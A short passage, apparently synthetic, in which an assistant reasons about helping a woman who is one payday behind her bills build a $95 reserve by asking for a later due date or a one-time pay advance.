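The assistant can still help her save. Her problem is that she is always one payday behind her bills, and a single reserve of $95 would let her wait every week. The assistant could help her ask the electricity company for a later due date, or her employer for a one-time advance. Without having to cash out, she would gain about $4 a week on average and could repay the $95 in around six months. If she then starts saying she will wait and cashing out anyway, with money in her account and no bill due, the assistant would have reason to ask again about self-control.
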